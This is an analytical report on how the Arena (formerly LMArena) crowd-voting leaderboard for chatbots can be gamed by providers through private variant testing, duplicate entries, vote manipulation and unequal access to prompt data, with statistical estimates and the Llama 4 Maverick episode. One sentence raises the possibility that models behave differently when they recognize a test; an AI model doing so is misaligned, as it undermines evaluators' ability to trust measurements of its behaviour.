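If Arena adopted all five changes, every provider would have the same chance to impress the same visitors, but Surge AI considers the visitors themselves the problem. In early January 2026, a user called jumploops posted the company's attack on the platform to the discussion site Hacker News under the title *LMArena is a cancer on AI*.

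Surge AI says voters skim two answers for a couple of seconds and click on the one that looks better. They have no reason to check facts, and nobody removes them for repeatedly choosing false answers. This makes it easier for a model to win with long replies, bold headings and emojis than with correct answers. As evidence, the company cites its own review of 500 votes, in which it disagreed with about half.

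Surge AI doesn't trust statistical corrections either, saying "you can't patch a broken foundation". Its doubt is reasonable, because a correction can remove the effect of anything software can count, such as words or bullet points, but not the effect of a confident falsehood unless someone has already checked the facts. Once someone has, the visitor's vote adds little information about the answer's accuracy.

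If laboratories decided that unpaid votes were worthless, some of the money they now spend on Arena would probably go to Surge AI and other firms that supply qualified raters. Sacra notes in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* that public benchmarks help companies like Surge AI sell their other products.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a similar verdict as part of a philosophical argument. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they conclude that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are "to typical users on typical queries". They contrast this with performance in sustained work where mistakes have consequences. The evidence they cite from *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't establish the point about persuasion. It concerns the advantages of certain providers, which could exist even if every voter had excellent judgment. Their point about sustained work is stronger,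 because a vote cast after a short exchange can't show how a long project would have turned out.

Landgrebe and Smith also have a stake in whether benchmarks are trusted, because their book argues that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible and rising benchmark scores are the main empirical argument against them. They acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't prove them right. They also distrust fixed tests and automated judges, so their argument doesn't support replacing Arena with either.

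*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) objects to how the votes are counted, a problem that would remain even if voters were careful. It argues that rankings "designed impartially and in good faith" remain open to manipulation if they use the Bradley-Terry model and let anyone vote, write prompts or enter models. The argument starts from Bradley-Terry's resemblance to the Borda count, which lets an AI model rise or fall because of battles between other models.

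Someone who wants model A to overtake model B can therefore vote against B whenever it meets a third model, C, even though A isn't involved. They can also vote honestly but ask only questions that A is good at, such as questions in a language that B handles badly. A provider can also enter copies of a model that does better against B than against A, and treating all providers equally doesn't prevent any of these tactics.

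Fleisig and colleagues want to repair crowd rankings, not abolish them. They propose verifying voters, giving different groups of prompts equal weight, and changing the formula so that wins by weak models count for less. Some of these repairs would make the platform less open, which is a drawback by Arena's own standards because openness brings in varied questions. These critics seem to have the least commercial interest in the debate. They work at universities, and research grants partly funded the paper. They also thank Arena's chief executive for "generous and thoughtful insights".

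### What the disagreement turns on

Someone can easily hold more than one of these positions, believing both that private testing is unfair and that voters are too fond of emojis. Part of the dispute is about what the ranking is for, which no experiment will settle. A reader who wants to know which model people enjoy using can learn that from the ranking even if the voters get their facts wrong. Most of the rest of the dispute depends on evidence.

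Arena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about what a provider gains by testing many variants and releasing the one with the best score. That variant's lead will be partly real and partly luck. Arena says the part due to luck disappears as new votes arrive, so its size and duration matter.

They also disagree about training on prompts and votes. If training on Arena's data makes a model better at unrelated work, the data are valuable and the only complaint is that some companies get more of them than others. But if the model gets better only at winning battles, new prompts offer less protection than Arena claims.

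Surge AI's case depends on how often voters prefer a worse answer, and on whether their mistakes favor particular models. Random mistakes will shrink the gaps between models but, given enough votes, mostly leave the order unchanged. If voters consistently reward length or confidence, models that give long or confident answers will rank too high, and collecting more votes will make the wrong order look more certain.

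Fleisig and colleagues focus on how many votes, prompts or extra models an attacker needs to manipulate a ranking. Nine million votes are a serious defense if moving a model takes hundreds of thousands of false votes, but a weak one if a few thousand are enough, especially when seven points separate first place from second.

Arena's most important claim, however, is that crowd voting can be useful despite some manipulation, as long as it resists manipulation better than the alternatives do. Even if its critics are right about every fault, the crowd ranking could still be the better guide if developers can train on the fixed tests, or if models behave differently when they recognize a test.

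## Does private testing inflate public scores?

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena. That put it second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was impressive for a model that anyone could download. But visitors to the site had voted on a different version of Maverick from the one Meta released. Meta's fine print described the version they voted on as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

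The experimental version gave expressive answers full of emojis, and users quickly noticed that the official version didn't, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The official version ranked 32nd when LMArena put it into battles, The Decoder reported. Style control, which corrects for length and formatting, had lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. These ranks aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the experimental version's advantage came from things the correction doesn't measure, such as tone.

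A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The model's name on the site ended in "Experimental", which hinted at the difference, and The Verge noted that no explicit rule forbade what Meta did. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles and promised to update the policy.

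Meta denied a separate rumor that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) writes that Meta eventually admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

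Willison told The Verge that Maverick's score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had earned it; Meta had released a different version. Private testing could have misled people even if Meta had released the version voters saw, because a company that tests many variants can publish whichever score happens to come out highest.

### 27 variants and two identical twins

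*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 audit of the platform, combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private variants, the auditors also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and noted how the anonymous models answered questions about their identity.

The auditors found 27 variants from Meta on the main ranking, all in March, just before Llama 4 came out. Meta had 16 more on the separate ranking for models that can read images, for a total of 43. On the main ranking, the auditors also found 10 variants from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. They suspect that only some providers knew they could test several variants at once. The counts could be somewhat wrong, because the auditors could easily have missed a variant and chatbots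 sometimes name the wrong maker. But in its published reply, LMArena disputed many of the audit's claims and not these counts.

The auditors also think the practice began before the period their sample covers. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and a newer Google model took it back on the 21st. A company would struggle to reach the top twice in a week with models it had developed one after the other.

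The auditors, most of whom worked at Cohere, couldn't see how Meta's variants had scored, so they ran an experiment with Cohere's models. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model, without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The auditors also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been strong candidates for release, and each slightly outscored the other on some internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059 on LMArena, with nine models in between.

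The auditors call the identical copies a very conservative test, because neither copy could be better than the other. A provider that published only the score of 1069 would have ranked four places higher than one that published only the 1052. But the 17-point gap alone is weak evidence of how much a provider can expect to gain.

### The best of several noisy scores

A model's score includes random error because only a limited number of people have voted. The 95% intervals for the two copies extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. Two scores with that much error for the same model will differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 points or more about 27% of the time. The auditors' result is therefore close to what chance alone would produce.

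The expected gain from publishing the better of two identical copies of a model is smaller than the gap between their scores. If the provider had entered the model only once, its score would sometimes have been lucky and sometimes unlucky. Picking the better of two scores gains about 6 points on average over a single entry.

The general rule is simple if the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. Suppose a provider tests $N$ identical variants with true strength $\beta$ and standard error $\sigma$, and variant $k$ gets the score $\hat\beta_k$. Then

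$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat\beta_k\right] = \beta + c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws $c_N$ is about 1.54. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of ten identical variants will therefore look about 17 points too good on average.

A score near the middle of the scale also has a standard error of about 11 after 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's current policy. The next table gives the average excess at 1,000 and 3,000 votes.

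| Identical variants tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. At the minimum number of votes, going from one variant to ten adds 17 points, and going from ten to 50 adds only 8 more. The auditors propose limiting each provider to about three private variants at a time. For a company with 27 variants, the limit would reduce the points it could gain by luck from 22 to 9, which is still more than the gap between first and second place on the text ranking in November 2026. The limit would also work only if providers couldn't test a new set of three every few weeks.

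Luck of this size can't explain much of the Llama 4 episode. In the Aya experiment, neighboring models were about four points apart. If models near the top were spaced the same way, falling from second place to 32nd would mean losing more than 100 points. Even the luckiest of 27 identical variants would rarely gain half that much, so voters must really have preferred the experimental Maverick to the released version.

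### When voters really do prefer the winner

Providers usually have several candidates that differ in their final training, so they rarely have a reason to test identical copies. Voters will prefer some of these candidates to others, so the highest score reflects both a real advantage and some luck.

Suppose the candidates' true strengths vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and their scores have the same standard error $\sigma$ as before. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the winner's score will exceed the average candidate's by $c_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. The share of this lead that is real is

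$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 11 points, the highest-scoring of ten candidates will lead the average by about 24 points, and half of that lead will be luck. If Arena then retests the winner with new voters, the winner's score should fall by about 12 points and stay there. If the candidates differ more, the lead is larger and a smaller share of it is luck.

The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B probably differed. Given their margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. Cohere would have learned something useful from the test, and if it had released the higher-scoring version, much of that version's lead would probably have lasted.

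The auditors' simulations combine the two effects. In one, the variants have an average score of 1200, and the simulated provider tests up to 50 of them and keeps the best. The second version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version gives none, so neither is a good basis for an estimate. Even a 50-point gain would require variants that differ a lot. If each had 1,000 votes, more than four-fifths of that gain would be real.

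In another simulation, one company's models are slightly worse on average than a rival's. The weaker company can still rank higher by testing several models and publishing the best, while the rival enters only one. If the lead is real, customers who share the voters' tastes will prefer the weaker company's product. But the ranking would mislead an investor who took it as proof that the company was better at building models, because the rival might have had an even better version that it never tested.

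### LMArena's reply and the second version

LMArena objected strongly to the simulation. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the original plot used no votes. The auditors had drawn random numbers around 1200 and plotted the largest, so the gain depended entirely on the spread they chose. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the auditors had confused real differences between models with random error.

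In LMArena's own simulation, which used real data from the platform and identical models, the best score after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes was about 11 points too high. The table above gives 14 points for the same case. LMArena's figure may be lower partly because ties make scores less variable than the simple formula assumes. The two results are still close, so LMArena was right that luck alone could not produce a gain of 100 points.

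LMArena's claim that the effect is minimal was less convincing. The top models are so close together that 11 points can move a model several places. LMArena also assumed at least 3,000 votes per model, whereas Arena now requires only 1,000 before it reports a private result or lists a public model. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, the same 50 tests would give an excess of about 19 points at the new minimum, instead of 11.

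LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary statistical noise. It complained, fairly, that the auditors had left out the intervals even though LMArena had supplied them. But the auditors' argument doesn't require a real difference between the copies, because a provider exploits noise when it publishes only its best score. LMArena also said there was no evidence that the copies' rankings would differ. That made more sense when models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. Now every model has its own rank, so a lucky score can lift a model above others that are just as good.

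In response, Singh, Nan and colleagues revised *The Leaderboard Illusion*. For the second version, they simulated individual battles, calculated the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, and estimated confidence intervals. They also added confidence intervals to the Aya scores. They kept their main conclusion and repeated it at NeurIPS, where they again listed private testing and "handpicking scores" as their first finding.

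The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice had been secret. The audit called it an "unstated policy", and LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024) had published a policy with a section on such models. But in the same reply LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Private testing was therefore public knowledge, but a small laboratory reading the rules might not have realized that it could enter ten versions of one model.

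LMArena says it ranks only public models so that visitors can use a ranked model and check the result for themselves. This justifies keeping private variants out of the ranking, but it doesn't justify omitting the footnote that Willison asked for.

### Whether pre-release votes count

LMArena's strongest argument was that the effect of luck disappears as new people vote. This takes longer if the published score includes votes from private testing, as it does at first. LMArena said in 2025 that it had been listing pre-tested models after 2,000 votes, counted "since the beginning of testing". A model could therefore enter the public ranking with the same lucky votes that led its maker to choose it.

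Arena's current policy still allows this, though the score is labeled preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy doesn't specify how many are enough or require Arena to discard the earlier votes at that point.

If the votes from the private test stay in, their effect fades gradually as new votes arrive. Suppose the best of ten identical variants has 1,000 private votes and a score that is 17 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, a third of its votes are from the private test, and the score is still almost 6 points too high. After 9,000 new votes, it is less than 2 points too high. These figures treat the score as a simple average of old and new votes, which is close enough for small differences. Selection bias eventually goes to zero, as LMArena said, but a provider gets the most publicity on launch day, when the bias is largest.

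Discarding the private votes would remove the bias immediately. The score would be noisier for a while, but equally likely to be too high or too low. Hays and colleagues likewise point out in their study of strategic providers that companies can't benefit from luck in private tests as long as the public score uses only fresh votes.

Arena can exclude a model's earlier votes without removing the model. In July 2026, according to its changelog, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. The model had been public on the site since June, so this wasn't a correction for private testing.

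### What Arena had changed by late 2026

The "provisional" label that LMArena adopted in May 2025 applied only when a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A provider with exactly ten would have avoided the label, even though picking the best of ten gives most of the chance boost in score that picking the best of 50 would. In September 2025 LMArena replaced the label with a "preliminary" tag for any model it has tested anonymously before release. The new rule covers many more models, but LMArena hasn't stated how many votes a model needs before the tag is removed, so outsiders can't tell when it should be.

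Arena has also kept its promise to state in its policy that providers may test multiple variants, but it has set no fixed limit on the number. It has not banned retracting scores, which was the auditors' main demand. If Arena published all of a provider's private scores, readers could estimate how much luck contributed to the top one. Ten variants within a few points of each other would suggest that the winner was mostly lucky, while a variant that led the rest by 60 points would probably be better than they were.

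Providers may reasonably not want rivals to see their failed experiments, and if every result were published, some might stop using the platform for early testing. The auditors accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Basing the public score only on votes cast after a provider chooses which model to release would keep lucky early votes from inflating it, and providers could still keep their failures private. But readers wouldn't know how many attempts a company needed, so they would still know little about its skill relative to companies that made only one.

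Arena's rules against a repeat of Llama 4 are more direct. By April 2026, Arena already required written confirmation that an early-release model matched the final product. The 30-day minimum for public access, up from two weeks in the 2024 policy, also gives Arena and its visitors more time to notice a difference.

In May 2025 Arena (then LMArena) said that from July 1 it would share "100% of the arena vote data used for the public leaderboard". In its current policy, it says only that it releases "a fraction of the data". With complete, dated votes, researchers could compare each model's results before and after its release, which would be the most direct way to measure how much private testing inflates scores. Arena could make this comparison itself and publish the result.

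### Copies as lottery tickets

Luck also affects public rankings when nobody has tested models privately. The model in first place has the highest of several hundred noisy scores, so it is probably lucky as well as good. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, measured how often the best model comes first, using data modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests. When the prompts were redrawn, the true best model came first between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. To include it 95% of the time, a list had to contain between 8 and 35 models. A simulation of Chatbot Arena showed similar instability.

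A provider can exploit random error in the scores by publicly releasing several copies of one model and advertising whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. The copies face different opponents and voters, so each score has its own random error. In their analysis, every copy is public and keeps its score, so a ban on hiding private results would not prevent the tactic.

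Suppose ten providers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one provider enters five copies of its model instead, it has five of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36%. The other nine providers' chances fall to about 7% each, even though their models haven't changed.

An extra copy can also hurt its provider, because it gives every other model a new opponent and slightly changes all the fitted scores. Hays and colleagues prove that this side effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes for each pair. Under those conditions, copying a model helps its provider whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard the provider cares about. Copying doesn't help if the model and its copies have no chance of winning, or if the provider is already certain to win.

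The proof assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, an assumption that favors the existing system. Earlier research showed that copies of a model could distort these rankings when voters have different tastes. Hays and colleagues show that limited data is enough to cause a problem even if all voters share the same tastes.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026, as the models' true strengths. They simulated votes, using each leaderboard's average number per pair of models, and added one to five copies of one model at a time. They then recorded the best rank that any copy achieved. On the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, a single extra copy raised some models by around eight places on average. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and the models that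 gained most had scores close to those of many other models.

Copying helped much less on the main text ranking, where each pair had more votes. The best models also gained little, partly because a model that never falls below third can rise by at most two places. But those two places may be worth more to a company than eight in the middle of the table, so counting places probably understates the temptation at the top. The simulations show what a provider could gain, and Hays and colleagues don't accuse any company of doing this.

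A simple ban on copies would be hard to enforce. Arena usually can't inspect the parameters of commercial models, and a provider could change each copy slightly. Two versions saved at slightly different points in the same training run would technically be different models but would still give the provider two chances at a high score.

### Making providers choose first

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that works without detecting copies. Each provider must rank its own models from best to worst. The platform calculates scores from the votes as usual, then lowers any model that has scored above one its maker ranked higher. If $\hat R_j$ is the ordinary score of model $j$, its corrected score is

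$$\check R_j = \min\{\hat R_k : k = j \text{ or the provider ranked } k \text{ above } j\}.$$

Suppose a provider enters two identical copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1440 and B scores 1460, the rule lowers B's score to 1440. If A scores 1460 and B scores 1440, both keep their scores. In each case the provider's best corrected score is A's score, which it would have had without entering B. Under the present system, its best score would be 1460 both times. The extra copy doesn't help under the rule because the provider has to rank the copies before it knows which will score higher by chance.

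The protection is approximate because adding a model still slightly changes every model's fitted score. In the simulations, the average gain from copying under the new rule was about zero, though a few models in crowded parts of the ranking could still rise by up to two places.

The rule can also make the ranking more accurate. A provider often knows which of its models is better, and the platform can use this knowledge to correct some random errors. If every provider ranks its models correctly, the largest error in the scores can't increase. In simulations, the rule produced an order closer to the true one than the present system did, often by dozens of swaps between neighboring models. The order usually stayed closer when providers made mistakes, and lost its advantage only when they made very many.

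Providers might not always answer honestly, though. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one that anyone can download. The closed model has no chance of leading the overall ranking, but the open one could lead among open models. If the company honestly ranks the closed model first and that model then gets an unlucky score, the rule will lower the open model's score too. The company would do better to claim that the open model was its best. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard, which removes this incentive but could rank the same two models in a different order on different leaderboards.

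A company may also not know which of its models people will prefer. One variant of the rule therefore applies the company's ranking only where the confidence intervals of two models overlap, and otherwise uses the votes. The company could also use private testing to learn the order of its own few models, which takes far fewer votes than ranking them among hundreds. As long as the public score came only from later votes, lucky results in the private test would not inflate it.

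Under its current policy, Arena doesn't ask providers to rank their models. If Arena adopted the rule, it would have to handle models that arrive one at a time, a problem Hays and colleagues leave open. A provider could enter a copy, wait for its score, then enter another and rank it above the first. The first copy's score would not limit the new one's, so the provider could keep entering copies until one scored high by chance. Arena added models to its leaderboards on most days in October 2026, so another entry would not have looked unusual.

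## Does access to voters' data improve models or only their scores?

An extra entry also brings its maker more data. When Arena draws a commercial model for a battle, it sends the visitor's prompt to the provider's servers, and the provider can keep a copy. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a company that runs its own API therefore sees every prompt its models answer. In 2025, a laboratory whose model ran on someone else's servers had to rely on public data sets or ask Arena for up to 20% of the data from its model's battles.

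Providers receive the prompts without the votes, so they need Arena's records to find out which answers people preferred. In 2025, LMArena offered early data on request to any provider that wanted to improve a model, though it could hide the opposing model's name. Arena's current policy mentions sharing data with providers only for private tests, so a provider that runs more of these tests gets more data. Training models on that data is an intended use.

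The number of prompts a provider receives depends on how many models it enters, how often Arena selects them and how long they stay. When the auditors increased their private variants from one to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Laboratories with few entries still have some access, since LMArena (2025) had released 1.5 million prompts for open research by April 2025, but published prompts are older than the ones a large provider can log every day.

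### Who received the prompts

The auditors estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google had 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many makers had a combined 29.7%. The auditors counted a model as fully open-source if it had a standard license such as MIT or Apache, and as open-weight if its license had more conditions, as Meta's does.

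The platform had collected about three million votes by then. Each battle calls two models, so that makes about six million calls. The averages below come from applying the auditors' percentages to that total.

| Type of model | Models | Share of calls | Average calls per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 31,000 |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 21,000 |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 13,000 |

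The average proprietary model received about one and a half times as much data as the average open-weight one. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. Meta's models count as open-weight, so comparing open and closed models understates large companies' advantage.

These figures probably understate how much data the largest companies saw. Arena seems to have removed private battles from the records the auditors used. Each prompt also goes to two models, so OpenAI, with 20.4% of the calls, saw a larger share of the prompts. That share would have been about 37% if Arena had paired models at random.

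LMArena accused the auditors of crediting open models with only 8.8% by leaving out open-weight ones such as Llama and Gemma. With those included, the auditors' figure is 38.6%, close to LMArena's own 40.9%. But the auditors counted calls, two per battle, and LMArena may have counted battles. Its reply doesn't make this clear. Elsewhere LMArena wrote that over 40% of battles "include an open model", which counts a battle between an open model and a closed one in full. If the 40.9% is also a share of battles, and the pairing was random, open models received only about 23% of the calls.

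### How often Arena draws each model

The auditors found that OpenAI and Google each peaked at 34% of a day's battles, with each figure based on one model on one day. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles they collected on February 28, 2025, a day after the date in its version name. On January 31, an unreleased Google model called "enigma" appeared in 52 of 152 battles, and another, "goblin", appeared in 36. Google may therefore have received prompts from as many as 88 of those battles through two models that weren't on the public leaderboard. Reka's peak of 3.3% was five battles out of 151.

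The daily samples are so small that the true rate for GPT-4.5 could have been anywhere from about 25% to 43%. Comparing each company's highest rate also favors companies with many models, because they have more chances of an unusually busy day, and Reka had only one model in the sample. But neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a tenfold gap.

LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. The auditors' data partly support this. Microsoft's phi-4, which anyone can download, reached 12.6%, while Anthropic's aging Claude 3 Opus never exceeded 1.7%. A model's age clearly mattered as well as its maker. But a company that releases a new model every few weeks will nearly always have one that LMArena shows often.

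Weighting the votes may keep uneven sampling from biasing the scores, but it can't give small laboratories the prompts they never received. Under the current rules, up to 80% of battles could also include a private variant.

The auditors wanted Arena to use a rule its own researchers had proposed in 2024. It draws pair $a$ with a probability proportional to the amount by which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair:

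$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a + 1}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $\hat\Sigma_a$ is the estimated variance of its result. If two pairs have the same estimated variance, one with 100 votes gets drawn about eight times as often as one with 400. The calculation doesn't use the provider's name, but the rule would still favor companies that release many models, because every new model starts with no votes.

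Arena hasn't committed to this rule, and its current policy doesn't specify how much it adjusts models' usual equal chances of being shown. To find out, outsiders would need regular reports of how often each model appears, which the auditors also asked for.

### Three versions of one model

To test whether the data are useful, the auditors trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter base model that Cohere uses for its Command models. Each version was trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples in total. The versions differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, math, code and multilingual material.

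The auditors then tested the three versions on Arena-Hard, a test built from the platform's prompts. GPT-4o, the automated judge, compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The auditors also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
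| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The auditors describe the change from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. On the scale of Arena scores, this change would be worth about 200 points, and the version with 30% Arena data gained three-quarters of that. The auditors did not try to find the best mix or settings. They also estimate that some proprietary providers have five to ten times as much Arena data as the audit used.

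LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an automated judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain 112% on the live site. The objection is correct, and the auditors' claim that training on the data significantly improves a model's ranking goes further than their experiment. Arena-Hard's makers found that it agrees closely with the human ranking, but they tested this on models that companies had built for general use. The agreement could be weaker for a model trained on the kind of prompt the test contains. The training data may also have included near-copies of the test questions, since visitors often repeat prompts.

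The result is still informative despite LMArena's objection, because the same judge assessed all three versions on the same prompts. A biased judge could exaggerate the gain, but the model clearly learned something from Arena data that raised its scores with that judge. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned this from the visitors' questions or from the answers that came with them.

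The MMLU scores only weakly support the auditors' conclusion that the gains are specific to Arena. MMLU mostly tests facts that a model learns before this stage of training, so a model could become much better at writing emails or explaining code without scoring higher. The 30% version also scored lower than the 70% version, which one would not expect if Arena data steadily damaged general knowledge. A better test would have people judge answers to requests that people had made outside Arena.

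### When the votes came from people

The *RSI Arena* experiment (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human votes. Ten leading AI models worked as training agents, each spending up to six days turning the same NVIDIA base model into a chatbot. Visitors to a conference and a website compared the chatbots in blind battles. Each agent then received the records and votes from its own chatbot's battles, typically a few hundred, and had three more days to improve it.

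In a second round of voting, with scores corrected for length and formatting, eight of the ten chatbots had moved closer to the version NVIDIA trained itself. The median gain was 28 points. On benchmarks, the median chatbot closed only two more percentage points of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version. Chatbots that gained more with voters didn't tend to gain more on benchmarks (the correlation between the two changes was −0.19).

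This looks like the auditors' result, now with human voters, but the samples are small. The second set of ratings used 1,096 votes, or about 200 battles per chatbot, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly 50 points. Huang and colleagues also measured every gain against NVIDIA's version, so an unlucky second round for that model would have made all ten chatbots look better. With only ten chatbots, a measured correlation of −0.19 is compatible with a moderately positive true correlation. Since every agent received both the votes and three more days, the comparison can't separate the effect of the votes from that of more training.

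The individual results show why "better" is hard to define here. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained most, going from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens (pieces of words) to 508. Many people would find the longer answers more useful, but a test that checks only the final result wouldn't measure that. The chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash fell by 18 percentage points on the benchmark measure, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in a format the scoring software could read. That drop is weak evidence about its ability, but its score for giving harmful help on a safety test also rose from 2.6 to 24.5, which would matter to anyone using the model.

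Both experiments suggest that training on battle data makes models do better in similar battles, and neither found much improvement on standard tests. But they didn't test the models on ordinary users' requests from a different source, so they don't show whether the improvement carries over to other uses. A provider with plenty of Arena data can expect a higher score from it, but how much the product improves for customers depends on how closely their questions and preferences match those of Arena's visitors.

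### New questions of a familiar kind

In the Frontier Systems podcast episode *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*, Arena's chief executive argued that nobody can game the platform because new users constantly refresh the questions. Arena's researchers had measured how new the questions are in *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, using 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted it as a repeat if it was similar enough to an earlier one. On a typical day, about 75% of prompts had no close match from any previous day. The figure was 80% in a comparison that included prompts from the same day but ignored people who sent the same prompt again that day.

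The auditors examined 197,217 single-message conversations that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing repeats within each month cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March. Both sides found that roughly four prompts in five are new, but they used different software and different thresholds for similarity, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

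Many of the repeats are no use to a developer. They include greetings, which make up 2.1% of prompts, and questions that one person puts to several pairs of models in turn. Others are well-known puzzles, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", which visitors send whenever a new model arrives. A company training on one month's data needs to know how many of those prompts will come back the next month. The auditors found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

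Even 9% could noticeably raise a provider's score. If a provider used the old prompts to raise its win rate from 50% to 75% on that 9% and gained nothing on the rest, its overall win rate would rise by just over two percentage points, or about 16 points in Arena score. That would have been enough to close the gap between Meta's best text model and the leader in November 2026. The real gain would probably be smaller because Arena limits very common prompts.

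A developer can also prepare for new prompts by training on the kinds that voters usually send. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, 37% of the prompts counted as hard, 21% tested whether a model follows instructions, 12% asked for creative writing and 7% were about math. Topics are uneven too. In one public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of prompts mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The jump on Arena-Hard suggests that this preparation works.

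Angelopoulos's argument holds only if the kinds of questions voters ask keep changing as well as the wording, but the kinds seem to change only slowly from month to month.

The mix of languages in prompts changes a great deal over longer periods. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese rose from between 5% and 7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the platform introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. A provider whose models are always in battles can follow these changes as they happen, while one that depends on published data will be training for last year's mix of prompts.

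### Models that stopped appearing

A retired model no longer collects prompts, and its score no longer reflects what visitors ask. The auditors found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, averaging ten battles or fewer between March 3 and April 23, 2025, but the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes all 205 as "silently deprecated", meaning their makers got no notice.

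The 205 models can't all have been silently retired. The auditors report that 64% of the silently retired models were open, which would be 131 of the 205, but their sample contained only 124 open models. Their breakdown by license suggests that the 205 include about 38 models the platform had officially retired, leaving about 167 silent removals.

In the corrected figures, open models were only slightly more likely to be retired than proprietary ones, but about 87% of them disappeared without notice, compared with about half of proprietary models.

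The rules at the time were also hard to check. The platform could retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. It didn't define "series", and it hosted many of the models for free, so it was unclear which prices it meant.

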